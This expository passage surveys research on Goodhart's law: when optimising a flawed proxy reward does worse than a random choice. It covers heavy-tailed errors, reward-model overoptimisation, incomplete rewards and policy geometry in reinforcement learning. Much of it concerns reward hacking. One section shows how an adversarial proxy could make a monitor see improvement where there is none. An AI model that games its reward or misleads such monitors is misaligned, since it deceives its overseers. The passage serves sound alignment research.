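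El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that there may be no limit to the harm when errors depend on true value. In their example, true value is always negative and averages −1. The errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but their tail gets thicker as true value gets worse. As the score threshold rises, the options that clear it increasingly come from the worse levels of true value, where the tail is thicker, so their expected true value falls towards minus infinity.

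El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proof shows that, for high bars, the expected true value falls at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the bar. This minimum fall grows extremely slowly, and the actual fall in their example is also slow. For a bar about a million times the standard deviation of the errors, the expected true value is between −3 and −4, and fewer than one option in 10²⁰ would clear the bar. The theorem shows that checking the average and variance of the errors at each level of true value can't rule out unlimited harm, but it doesn't show that an optimiser with a realistic number of options would do much harm.

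For true value to fall faster, low value and large errors must be more closely linked. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, a 2025 follow-up by Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi, analyses an example in which true value averages 1 and can't go below 0, and options with lower true value have longer-tailed errors. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² over all options. Keeping only options that score above 100 then leaves about one in 10,000, and their expected true value is about 0.0001, compared with 1 for a random pick.

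Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that, at a given bar, true value falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter. But fewer options clear a given bar when the tail is lighter. The same formula closely approximates both the share of options that clear a high bar and their expected true value. If the optimiser selects the top one in 10,000, the expected true value is therefore about 0.0001 whether the tail is somewhat lighter or somewhat heavier. The weight of the tail makes little difference here to someone choosing how many options to draw, because the loss of true value comes from the link between errors and value.

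The follow-up also treats correlated bell curves. With a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance, the expected goal above a high bar m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees that a + c is positive and that selection helps. If the error varies more, a + c can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, raising the bar by one unit lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a unit. But a + c is also the covariance between the goal and the proxy, so this proxy would be negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and a random sample would reveal the problem before any optimisation. The more dangerous proxies resemble the first interview, where score and value rise together among ordinary options and diverge only at the top.

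### The unethical optimisation principle

A related argument concerns how often an optimiser chooses an undesirable kind of option. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) consider a company whose AI system searches for the strategy with the highest return. One of their examples is motor insurance, where a British newspaper reported in 2018 that several insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums to a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than to an otherwise identical one called John Smith. A pricing system might arrive at such a strategy because it is profitable, without anyone intending it.

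Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if the public, customers or regulators might later penalise the company for it, for example with a fine or a boycott. The apparent return that the AI system maximises leaves this cost out. If a fraction η of the available strategies is unethical, a random pick is unethical with probability η. The maximiser's choice is unethical with some other probability, p_U. They compare the two by their odds:

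Υ = [p_U / (1 − p_U)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

If Υ is 1, the maximiser is no more likely to choose an unethical strategy than a random pick is. If Υ is 10 and one strategy in a hundred is unethical, the maximiser chooses an unethical one about 9% of the time.

Ignoring the cost makes unethical strategies look better than they are. Their apparent returns are higher on average, by an amount Δ, and more spread out, by a factor of 1 + γ. The consequences of these two advantages depend on the tails of the returns. With bell-curve returns, p_U approaches 1 as the number of strategies grows, provided either Δ or γ is above zero. This holds however small η is, as long as it stays fixed. With power-law returns, p_U approaches

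η(1 + γ)^ν / (1 − η + η(1 + γ)^ν),

where a larger ν means a lighter tail. The average advantage Δ drops out of the formula, because a fixed bonus hardly matters when the best returns are enormous.

In the 2019 version of the paper, Beale and colleagues simulated searches through 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. The unethical strategies' returns were half a standard deviation higher on average, with a 20% wider spread. When returns followed a bell curve, the best-scoring strategy was unethical 86.8% of the time. When returns had power-law tails (Student's t with 12 degrees of freedom), the figure was 50.1%, close to the 49.8% that the formula gives for an unlimited number of strategies. With the same average advantage but no extra spread, the figures were 41.4% for the bell curve and 20.4% for Student's t.

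Heavy tails therefore reduce the danger here, although they destroyed the gains from selection when errors were independent. In both cases they make the top places depend more on luck. If that luck is independent of true value, a high score depends less on true value, which is bad for the optimiser. But luck that ethical and unethical strategies share also makes the unethical ones' advantage matter less, so their share of the top places does not approach 100%.

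Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators examine the top-ranked strategies, since these will contain a disproportionate number of unethical ones. But the share of unethical strategies in that group would understate the chance that the winner is unethical. In their bell-curve simulations, an average of 38.6% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, compared with 86.8% of the winners. The calculation also treats each strategy's return as an independent draw. Similar strategies usually have similar returns, so 10,000 strategies may behave like a much smaller number.

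The maximiser does far worse than a random pick at choosing ethically, but it may not do worse on the company's own return after penalties. Beale and colleagues assume that ethical and unethical options have the same distribution of returns once the hidden cost is subtracted. If the size of that cost is also unrelated to those returns, it is an independent error in the score, and the maximiser's expected return after penalties is at least that of a random pick. The company could pay its fines and still come out ahead, while its customers would be treated unethically much more often than under a random choice.

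### Best-of-n selection with language models

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). A reward model is a neural network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements to measure true quality would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences and used them as proxies. A language model generated up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, and the researchers selected the one the proxy scored highest.

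The gold reward rose at first as n increased, and later fell. Gao and colleagues set the average gold reward of the base policy to 0, so any negative value would mean that the chosen answer was worse than a single random one. They found that the curve follows

R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The quantity d² measures how far the selected answers depart from the base policy, while α and β depend on the proxy. They found that the gold reward falls after its peak, but this doesn't by itself put the winner below the n = 1 level. In the formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to 0, the n = 1 level, at d = α/β, so the break-even point is at twice the peak's d and four times its d².

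Because d² grows with the logarithm of n, reaching this distance can take a huge number of answers. A proxy whose gold reward peaked at 10 answers would break even at about 740, and one that peaked at 100 would break even at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues drew 60,000 answers, so a proxy's gold reward would have to peak by about 32 answers for its pick to become worse than a random one within that range. The formula implies that every proxy with a positive β eventually does worse than a random pick, but for a good proxy this would happen far beyond the range of any test.

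The quality of the base policy also affects the comparison. Gao and colleagues tested policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, which left less room for improvement. Gold reward peaked at almost the same d² for both policies.

It is less clear why the gold reward fell at all. If the gold reward and the proxies' errors had been independent of each other and had both followed a bell curve, the gold reward would have kept rising with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must be involved. To test whether heavy tails could be responsible, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores of the chat model's text were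 roughly bell-shaped, and only one of the tests, on random tokens, was ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors and true quality are linked, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

A fall below the n = 1 level would prove that the proxy gave bad answers an advantage, because independent errors can't cause one. A fall from the peak is not enough, since independent errors with an uneven distribution can also cause that, as the second interview shows.

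Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies learned from up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. With M for the number of comparisons and K for the permitted departure from the base policy (d² in the case of best-of-n), they found that the gain over the base policy is roughly proportional to

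√min(log M, K).

Drawing more answers increases the gain until it levels off at a ceiling set by the preference data. More data raises this ceiling slowly. By the formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the largest possible gain by only about a quarter. The formula fitted the measurements well across all proxy sizes, with both noisy and noiseless preferences.

Under this law, the gain levels off above the n = 1 level and never falls below it. Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with bell-curve rewards, that a proxy can keep its gain above zero under any amount of optimisation. The proxy scores each answer in a fixed set by the share of comparisons it wins against the others. Noise in the comparisons makes some scores wrong, but nothing in the model gives bad answers an advantage. The proof therefore doesn't cover a proxy with a flaw that systematically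 gives some bad answers high scores.

Experiments with mathematics problems have tested both an ordinary proxy and a deliberately adversarial one. In the tests of the ordinary proxy, a weak language model wrote n solutions to each problem, and a classifier trained to recognise correct reasoning picked the one it rated highest. The share of correct answers often rose with n and then fell, but again this doesn't establish that it fell below the share for a single random solution.

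For the hostile version, the experimenters combined the classifier with a stronger one that was better at telling right from wrong, and subtracted the stronger one's score:

(1 − ε) × weak score − ε × strong score.

When ε is small, the combined score mostly follows the weak classifier, but it ranks the worse solution higher when two are nearly tied. Correctness dropped sharply before the weak score fell much. At ε = 0 the optimiser picks the solution with the highest weak score, and others usually score almost as high. Switching to one of them barely lowers the weak score but can greatly reduce correctness.

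Suppose, as a simple model, that the weak and strong scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, and treat the strong score as true quality. At ε = 0.1, selection achieves 99.5% of its usual gain in weak score but only 82% of its usual gain in true quality. At ε = 1/3, the gain in true quality is zero, but the weak score still shows 87% of its usual gain. A supervisor who monitored only the weak score would therefore see a substantial improvement in solutions that were no better than random picks. At larger ε, the chosen solution is worse than a random one.

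## Rewards that leave out something of value

When a proxy omits something of value, an agent with limited resources can raise its score by taking resources away from the omitted good. The highest-scoring options therefore tend to have too little of it. This links the score's error to true value, which is the condition under which the highest-scoring option can be worse than a random pick.

### Several goods and one limit

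In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the state of the world by L attributes, such as the quality or diversity of what a website shows its users. True utility, their term for the true reward of a state, rises with every attribute. Cost also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Once the agent reaches that limit, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent gradually changes the world until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value. If there is no highest value, the proxy keeps rising.

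Their first theorem is that if this process settles in some state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it a little without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the process would not have settled in that state.

Driving an omitted attribute to its lowest value may do little harm if that value is tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any level of true utility u, a state is acceptable if it is worth at least u. The theorem requires the set of feasible and acceptable states to be compact for every u, which means roughly that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or unacceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, provided an omitted attribute can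 fall far enough, this condition holds if and only if optimising every incomplete proxy eventually drives true utility down to u or below, for every u.

The main step of the proof resembles the first theorem. By compactness, one of the feasible, acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them. From there, the agent can lower an omitted attribute and raise a counted one, which gives a higher score than any of those states has. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must therefore leave the acceptable states.

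Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the compactness condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it holds if utility and cost are each a sum of terms, one per attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always costs at least some fixed amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

Their paper compares the outcome with the starting state, not with a random policy. But because u can be any number, it can be set below a random policy's expected utility, in which case the optimiser eventually does worse than that policy too. This holds only if the random policy's expected utility does not also drop when the omitted attribute can fall further. If random actions hardly change anything, as Marklund and colleagues assume in their examples, a random policy yields about the same utility as the starting state, so the two comparisons coincide.

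Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which they imagine is high in diversity and well-being. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens when the proxy counts any other pair of attributes.

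The starting levels in this example are an assumption, but a comparison with random behaviour doesn't need them. If the 100 is treated as a budget of users' attention and divided at random among the four attributes, with every division equally likely, the expected true utility is 18.3. The best possible is 20. A maximiser that gives equal weight to two attributes and ignores the others gets 14.1. One that ignores only a single attribute gets 17.3, which is still slightly worse than the random division. The losses are limited because the square of an attribute rises again below zero, so the agent gains nothing by pushing an omitted attribute below zero. The theorem instead assumes that cost always rises with each attribute.

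### Two goods and a fixed budget

With only two goods, it is possible to calculate how small a good's weight in the proxy must be before the optimiser loses to a random split. Suppose a household values food and heating equally, and an agent spends a share x of the budget on food and the rest on heating. True utility is

½ log x + ½ log(1 − x),

so doubling the spending on a good always adds the same amount of utility, however much the household already has. The best split is even and gives a utility of −0.69. If the agent picks x at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, log x averages −1 and so does log(1 − x). The expected utility of a random split is therefore −1.

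Now suppose an optimiser's proxy gives food a weight of ε instead of ½:

ε log x + (1 − ε) log(1 − x).

This is highest when x = ε, so the optimiser spends a share ε on food, and true utility is ½ log(ε(1 − ε)). It equals −1 when ε(1 − ε) = e⁻², or about 0.135, which gives ε ≈ 0.16. Below that weight the random split has the higher expected utility. At ε = 0.05 the optimiser gets −1.52, at 0.01 it gets −2.31, and as ε approaches 0 its loss grows without limit. (The same happens to heating if ε is above 0.84.)

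A random split usually does better than its average, because a few very lopsided splits pull the average down. A random split is more lopsided than the optimiser's with probability 2ε. At ε = 0.2, the optimiser has the higher average, −0.92, but the random split still does better in 60% of draws. A random policy that tossed a coin to allocate each of 1,000 pounds would do better still. It would almost certainly spend between 45% and 55% on food, so it would nearly always beat an optimiser with ε below 0.45.

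The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table compares logarithmic utility with the average of the square roots of the two shares and with the average of the shares themselves.

| Returns to spending | Best split | Random split | Optimiser that omits one good | Random split wins if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.69 | −1 | no lower limit | 0.16 |
| Square root | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
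| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |

With square-root returns, the random split beats the optimiser over a wider range of errors, but by a smaller margin. The range is wider because a wrong weight changes the optimiser's spending more when returns diminish slowly. For example, a weight of 0.3 for food leads it to spend only 16% of the budget on food. The margin is smaller because spending nothing on food now loses only a limited amount of value.

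With linear returns and equally valuable goods, every split is equally good. If heating provides 70% of the value and food 30%, a random split gets 0.5 on average, an agent that ignores food gets 0.7 and an agent that ignores heating gets 0.3. The maximiser does worse than the random split only if its proxy favours the less valuable good. Under logarithmic utility, omitting a good that provides even 1% of the value causes an unlimited loss, while the random split averages −1 whatever the weights are. An unlimited loss is plausible for food, which people can't live without, but not for most other things a household buys.

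A proxy can also cause unlimited harm if it counts both goods but ignores their diminishing returns. Suppose the proxy is 0.49 times the share spent on food plus 0.51 times the share spent on heating. The agent then spends everything on heating, although the weights are nearly right. If true utility is logarithmic, the result is as bad as if the proxy had left food out.

### When the theorem's assumptions fail

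*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives an example in which lower limits on the attributes protect people from optimisation of the proxy. The attributes are happiness, x, and beauty, y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. This is the household's problem in different units. The agent spends 2ˣ on happiness and 2ʸ on beauty from a budget of 20, so returns are logarithmic and each good gets at least one unit.

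A maximiser that counts only happiness puts 19 units into happiness and one into beauty, for a true utility of about 4.25. If the world started at x = y = 2, with a true utility of 4, this is an improvement, because the starting state used only 8 of the 20 units. If it started at x = y = 3, with a true utility of 6, the maximiser has made things worse. Compactness holds in both cases, so designers can't tell from compactness alone whether a proxy will do harm from their starting state.

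A random policy that always spent all 20 units, with every split above the minimum equally likely, would average 6.08 and easily beat the maximiser. But a random pick among all the feasible values of x and y would average only about 3.8, because many of them leave much of the budget unspent. A maximiser would put those unspent resources to use, even with a badly incomplete proxy.

Neth also objects that compactness is too strict a condition, since it excludes any true utility that has a lower limit. Suppose true utility is an S-shaped function of x + y that flattens out at both ends. The ranking of states doesn't change, and the maximiser still sacrifices beauty for happiness. The harm has a limit, so the theorem no longer applies, but the proxy still leads to a poor outcome. In another of Neth's examples, returns are linear and the proxy does no harm. True utility is x + 2y, x + y can be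 at most 5, and the proxy counts only y. Spending everything on y maximises the proxy and also gives the highest possible true utility, 10, compared with 7.5 for a random split.

The theorem also assumes that the agent is free to change the omitted attributes and that its proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax both assumptions. If the agent has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, it can raise a suitably chosen proxy only by raising true utility. They accept that this is hard in practice, because the designers would have to protect many attributes they haven't listed.

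Alternatively, the designers can replace the proxy at regular intervals. For the household, they could count only the scarcer good and switch whenever the other becomes scarcer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility rises with each step if the steps are small enough and the agent never wastes what it takes from the omitted goods. An agent that might be wasteful could destroy a great deal of heating for a tiny gain in food, so switching it off at once gives the best guarantee.

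### Counting every good at the wrong rate

Listing every attribute that people value would not remove the problem. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that rise with every valued attribute but trade attributes off against each other at the wrong rate. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the feasible region is bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind leads to a true utility of v or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility of v or less.

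In their example, a restaurant's agent cares about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Under some proxies that value both, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem implies that if any frontier state is worth less than a random policy achieves on average, some proxy that counts everything still leads to a worse result than the random policy. This condition is easy to satisfy, as the household's budget shows, but meeting it shows only that such a proxy exists. Cross and colleagues point out that the probability of ending up with one depends on how training produces proxies, which their model does not specify.

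Heitzig and Simon Dima developed a model in which the errors are random, so their average effect can be calculated. The model comes from the SatisfIA project, which designs agents that aim for a satisfactory result instead of the highest possible one. Heitzig (2024) documents the project in the series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. In the model, an agent divides a household's budget among k goods with logarithmic returns. The true value of each good is random, and the agent's estimate is that value multiplied by a random error. The logarithms of the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. An error of one standard deviation makes an estimate too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 20 at σ = 3.

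The agent spends on each good in proportion to its estimated value. Compared with the best split, it loses utility equal to the total value of the goods times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the right shares and the chosen ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. As the estimate for any single good approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

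Heitzig and Dima tested whether a higher score still meant a better split by generating random splits, ranking them by estimated utility and averaging the true utility at each rank over many sets of values and errors. At σ = 1, true utility rose throughout the ranking of 1,000 splits, from about −50 at the 200th place, counting from the bottom, to about −37 at the top. At σ = 3, it rose until about the 950th place and then fell sharply, so an agent would do better to choose the split at the 95th percentile than the one with the highest score. The fall was greater when there were fewer goods and when their values were similar. Heitzig and Dima suggest that with many goods, very few random splits come close to the optimum under either the true or the estimated values.

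For an agent that is free to choose any split, a short calculation shows when maximising the estimate is also worse than splitting the budget at random. When there are many goods, Heitzig and Dima's approximation puts the agent's average loss at σ²/2 per unit of total value. If τ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the true values, a random split loses about 0.58 + τ²/2. The random split therefore wins on average when

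σ² > 1.15 + τ².

If all the goods are equally valuable, the threshold is at σ ≈ 1.07, just above the first setting and far below the second. A larger τ helps the maximiser, because a random split doesn't depend on the differences in value. The approximation is less reliable at large σ, but a direct calculation with two equally valuable goods gives the same result. The maximiser loses 0.2 at σ = 1 and 1.1 at σ = 3, while a random split loses 0.3.

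The maximiser in this model takes its estimates at face value. An agent that knew how widely values and errors vary would treat an extreme estimate as probably mistaken and move it towards the typical value. Heitzig and Dima expect such an agent to avoid the fall at the top of the ranking, unless it misjudges the size of the errors.

### Learning values from a ranking

In the second SatisfIA model, the agent knows which five quantities matter but has to infer what people want from a few examples. Each quantity lies between −1 and 1. True utility is a random polynomial, with powers up to the third in each quantity, multiplied by a factor that makes it zero at the edges of the range. A person ranks 20 random states from worst to best, with small errors. The agent's proxy is the polynomial with the smallest coefficients that reproduces this ranking.

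Heitzig and Dima ran this 100 times and checked each proxy on 1,000 new states. In about a quarter of the runs, the state with the highest proxy score was among the worst 200 by true utility. A random pick would be among the worst 200 only 20% of the time, so they describe the agent as worse than random in this respect.

The evidence for this is weak. If the true rate were 20%, a result of 25 or more out of 100 would occur about 13% of the time. The agent's choice was among the best 100 states in about a quarter of the runs, compared with 10% for a random pick, and in the better half about half of the time. If its choices were spread evenly within these bands, their average rank would be about 525 out of 1,000, where higher is better, slightly above the 500 expected from a random pick. The agent mainly takes larger risks than a random policy, with more excellent results and perhaps more terrible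 ones. This is not surprising, since such a polynomial can have 1,024 coefficients and the agent sees only 20 examples.

### When to maximise a reward that may be wrong

An agent that doesn't know which reward is correct may do best by pursuing only one of them. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of three squares. It is 50.1% confident that it earns 1 for each turn on the left square and 49.9% confident that it earns 1 for each turn on the right square. The robot can't find out which is true. It should go left and stay there, for an expected reward of 0.501 per turn. If it went back and forth to cover both possibilities, it would spend half its time on the middle square, which earns nothing, and average 0.25. A random walk that spent equal time on each square would average 0.33.

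The robot may even be right to choose a reward that is probably wrong. If three candidate rewards have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and each is satisfied only on its own square, the robot should still go to the first candidate's square, even though that candidate has a 60% chance of being false.

This conclusion depends on linear returns. Armstrong also considers a version in which each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The robot then keeps returning to both squares forever, however unlikely one of the candidates is. Armstrong argues that people's own values have diminishing returns, so a world with twice as much friendship and no fun would be worse than one with both. The rewards people write down are often linear, which in Armstrong's view is why they fear the extreme outcomes of optimisation.

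The agent should also maximise the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and not just the most likely one. If the robot could also reach a square worth 0.7 under the first reward and 0.5 under the second, it would expect 0.60 there, more than on the left square. The candidates should be on a common scale, or the agent will focus on whichever is easiest to raise. The correct reward must be among the candidates, and its probability must not be too low just because the reward is complicated. Armstrong considers this the hardest condition to ensure. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the argument assumes the agent can't learn more about the true reward. Shah argued that when it can, committing to the current best guess is almost always worse than learning more.

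Armstrong's earlier post, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, applies the same approach to rewards that omit things people value. In its example, people care about five known variables and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000, and investing 200 in a variable raises it to about 14, which fits square-root returns. An agent that maximises only the known variables invests 200 in each of them and nothing in the rest.

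With square-root returns, the maximiser then achieves an average value of 0.67 across the 105 variables that people care about. A random division of the budget among all 1,005 variables would give 0.88, even though it spends about nine tenths of the budget on variables that nobody cares about. An agent that assigns each unknown variable a one-in-ten chance of mattering, and maximises the expected average, gets 1.17 by investing about 67 in each known variable and 0.67 in each unknown one. This approach requires a list that includes the variables that matter, but the list doesn't have to identify them.

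Armstrong's later post *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* acknowledges this limit. If an AI system's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no way of combining the two will add human happiness to that target.

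## Decisions over time: why a proxy can track the goal under random behaviour and fail under optimisation

An agent that acts over time can return to the same state repeatedly. If the proxy overrates that state, the error is added at every visit and can dominate the agent's proxy return. A random policy visits the state only occasionally, so the error has little effect on its proxy return. A designer who tests a proxy on random behaviour may therefore find it accurate and still get the worst possible policy by maximising it.

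### Policies as points in a solid

Let μ(s, a) be the share of its time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Its average reward per step is

J = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. (If later rewards count for less, so do later visits.) The shares depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so the same shares give both the true return and the proxy return. If one policy's shares lie halfway between those of two others, both of its returns lie halfway between theirs too.

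Each policy is a point whose coordinates are the shares. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that these points fill a many-sided solid. The solid's corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. With |S| states and |A| actions, the solid has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For 25 squares and five actions, it has 100 dimensions and up to 3 × 10¹⁷ corners.

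A reward is a direction in this space. Maximising it means moving as far as possible in that direction, to a corner, or to an edge or face where every point ties. The uniformly random policy lies inside the solid, so its return is a weighted average of the returns at the corners. Unless all corners tie, some are worse than the random policy and some are better. Whether maximising the proxy beats the random policy on the true reward therefore depends on which corner the proxy leads to.

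### A small error with the worst possible result

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an environment with three states, which can be thought of as waiting, preparing and reaching a goal. Waiting earns 0 per step, preparing earns −1 and the goal earns a large reward M. In each state the agent can move or stay. A move from waiting to preparing succeeds only with a small probability ε, while a move from preparing always reaches the goal. After one step at the goal, the agent returns to waiting.

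Their diagram uses M = 20 and ε = 1/15, which are enough to work out how much time is spent in each state under each policy. Suppose the proxy reward is correct for waiting and for the goal, but is 2 instead of −1 for preparing.

| Policy | Waiting | Preparing | Goal | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for ever | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always move | 15/17 | 1/17 | 1/17 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
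| Move to preparing and stay | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Uniformly random | 30/33 | 2/33 | 1/33 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The policies fill a triangle with the three deterministic policies at its corners. The policy that maximises the proxy prepares for ever and earns −1 per step, the lowest possible true return. The random policy earns 0.55, about half the best possible return.

Few checks on random behaviour would have revealed the problem. Over the states that the random policy visits, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.98. The policy's proxy return is only 0.18 higher than its true return, because it spends 6% of its time preparing. Within the plane of the triangle, the directions of the two rewards differ by less than 8 degrees.

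This small angle matters because the triangle is long and flat. No policy can spend more than 1/17 of its time at the goal, so the edge from "always move" to "prepare for ever" is almost perpendicular to both rewards. The true reward leans 5.6 degrees from the perpendicular towards "always move", and the proxy leans 2.0 degrees towards "prepare for ever". The maximiser switches from "always move" to "prepare for ever" once the proxy's reward for preparing passes 1.25, while the random policy stays the same.

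A proxy is likely to overrate preparing. People choose to prepare because of what it leads to, but a learning algorithm may treat their choices as evidence that preparing is rewarding in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards from human choices can produce a reward that measures a state's future prospects instead of its immediate worth. Compared with waiting, those prospects in the example are worth 16.8 more for preparing and 18.9 more for the goal. A proxy that blends 13% of this value into the true reward is enough to make the maximiser prepare for ever.

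They prove that for any fixed blend, however small, the maximiser earns −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough. The random policy earns a positive return whenever M is above 2, so it beats the maximiser in all of these cases. The theorem covers only this environment, but they expect similar failures wherever an agent can't return often to the states with high reward but can remain in states that lead to them.

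### Proxies that can never mislead

The same geometry explains why Skalse and colleagues found so few unhackable proxies, meaning proxies for which a higher proxy return never brings a lower true return. If two rewards point in different directions, then from any policy inside the solid, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, so the two rewards rank the policies before and after that step differently.

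Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open region, which means roughly that it has volume in the space of policies. If two rewards never rank two policies in such a set in opposite orders, then either they rank all of its policies identically or one of them gives them all the same value. The set of all policies that can randomise contains an open region, as do the set of policies whose proxy return is within some small distance of the maximum and the set of nearly deterministic policies. Considering only the policies that a good optimiser is likely to reach therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

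The visit counts of a finite list of policies are separate points, so a reward can sometimes change direction without reversing the order of any pair. Skalse and colleagues state a theorem that a useful unhackable proxy exists whenever at least two policies on a finite list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. On a line, a reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all tie. For example, with two policies that differ in true return, any proxy that doesn't make them tie ranks them either correctly or backwards.

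We can infer little about how well a maximiser will do from the fact that its proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy gives 1 for each. This proxy is hackable because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen but is worth less. Yet the robot that maximises it cleans all three rooms and achieves a true value of 5.5, the highest possible. A robot that tossed a coin for each room would average 2.75.

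Another of their proxies counts only the attic, although each of the three rooms is truly worth 1. A robot that cleans the attic and then stops maximises the proxy but earns a true reward of 1, less than the coin-tossing robot's average of 1.5. If it also tossed a coin for each of the other two rooms, it would still maximise the proxy and would earn 2 on average. The definition classes both proxies as hackable and doesn't distinguish between them.

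The definition also treats both directions of disagreement alike. Skalse and colleagues point out that overlooking behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return is usually harmless, since an agent is very unlikely, for example, to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

### Why true return rises and then falls

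Optimisers usually approach the best corner gradually, which produces the familiar rise and fall in true return. Karwowski and colleagues study an optimiser that always moves in the direction that raises proxy return fastest, and they expect most training methods to follow a roughly similar path.

Inside the solid, the optimiser moves straight along the proxy's direction. True return also rises if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. When the optimiser reaches the boundary, it has to turn and move along the boundary in whichever direction still raises proxy return. That direction may lower true return. In two dimensions, true return falls when the perpendicular to the boundary lies between the directions of the two rewards.

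In the three-state environment, an optimiser that starts from the random policy first crosses the inside of the triangle, and true return rises from 0.55 to 0.98. It then follows an edge to "always move", where true return peaks at 1.12, and turns onto the edge towards "prepare for ever". Along this edge, proxy return climbs from 1.29 to 2 while true return falls from 1.12 to −1. The policy becomes worse than random once its proxy return passes about 1.48.

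An optimiser that stopped between 1.29 and 1.48 would already have passed its peak but would still beat the random policy. A plot of proxy return would show no sign of either point, since it rises all the way. It does rise more slowly for a given distance after each turn. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this slowing is general, and use it to explain why drops become more likely as optimisation continues. The later stretches of boundary are closer to perpendicular to the proxy, so a smaller angle between the rewards is enough to send true return down. (They also derive a rule for stopping early from this.)

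### How often optimisation ended below its starting point

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated environments and rewards at random. Their environments included:

- square grids with sides of 2 to 14 squares;
- grids with a cliff along one edge, into which the agent sometimes slipped;
- branching trees;
- networks of 2 to 512 states with random transitions.

For each environment, they drew a true reward and an unrelated one, then blended the two to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to far from it. They increased the optimisation in steps from almost none, where the policy is close to uniformly random, to almost complete. Because the steps start near random behaviour, their experiments are unusually relevant to comparing it with optimisation.

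True return fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Most drops were small, and their sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, fitted lines from follow-up tests imply an average drop of about 0.03 or less, counting cases without a drop as zero. Drops were larger when the angle between the rewards was wider, and slightly larger when the agent gave more weight to the future.

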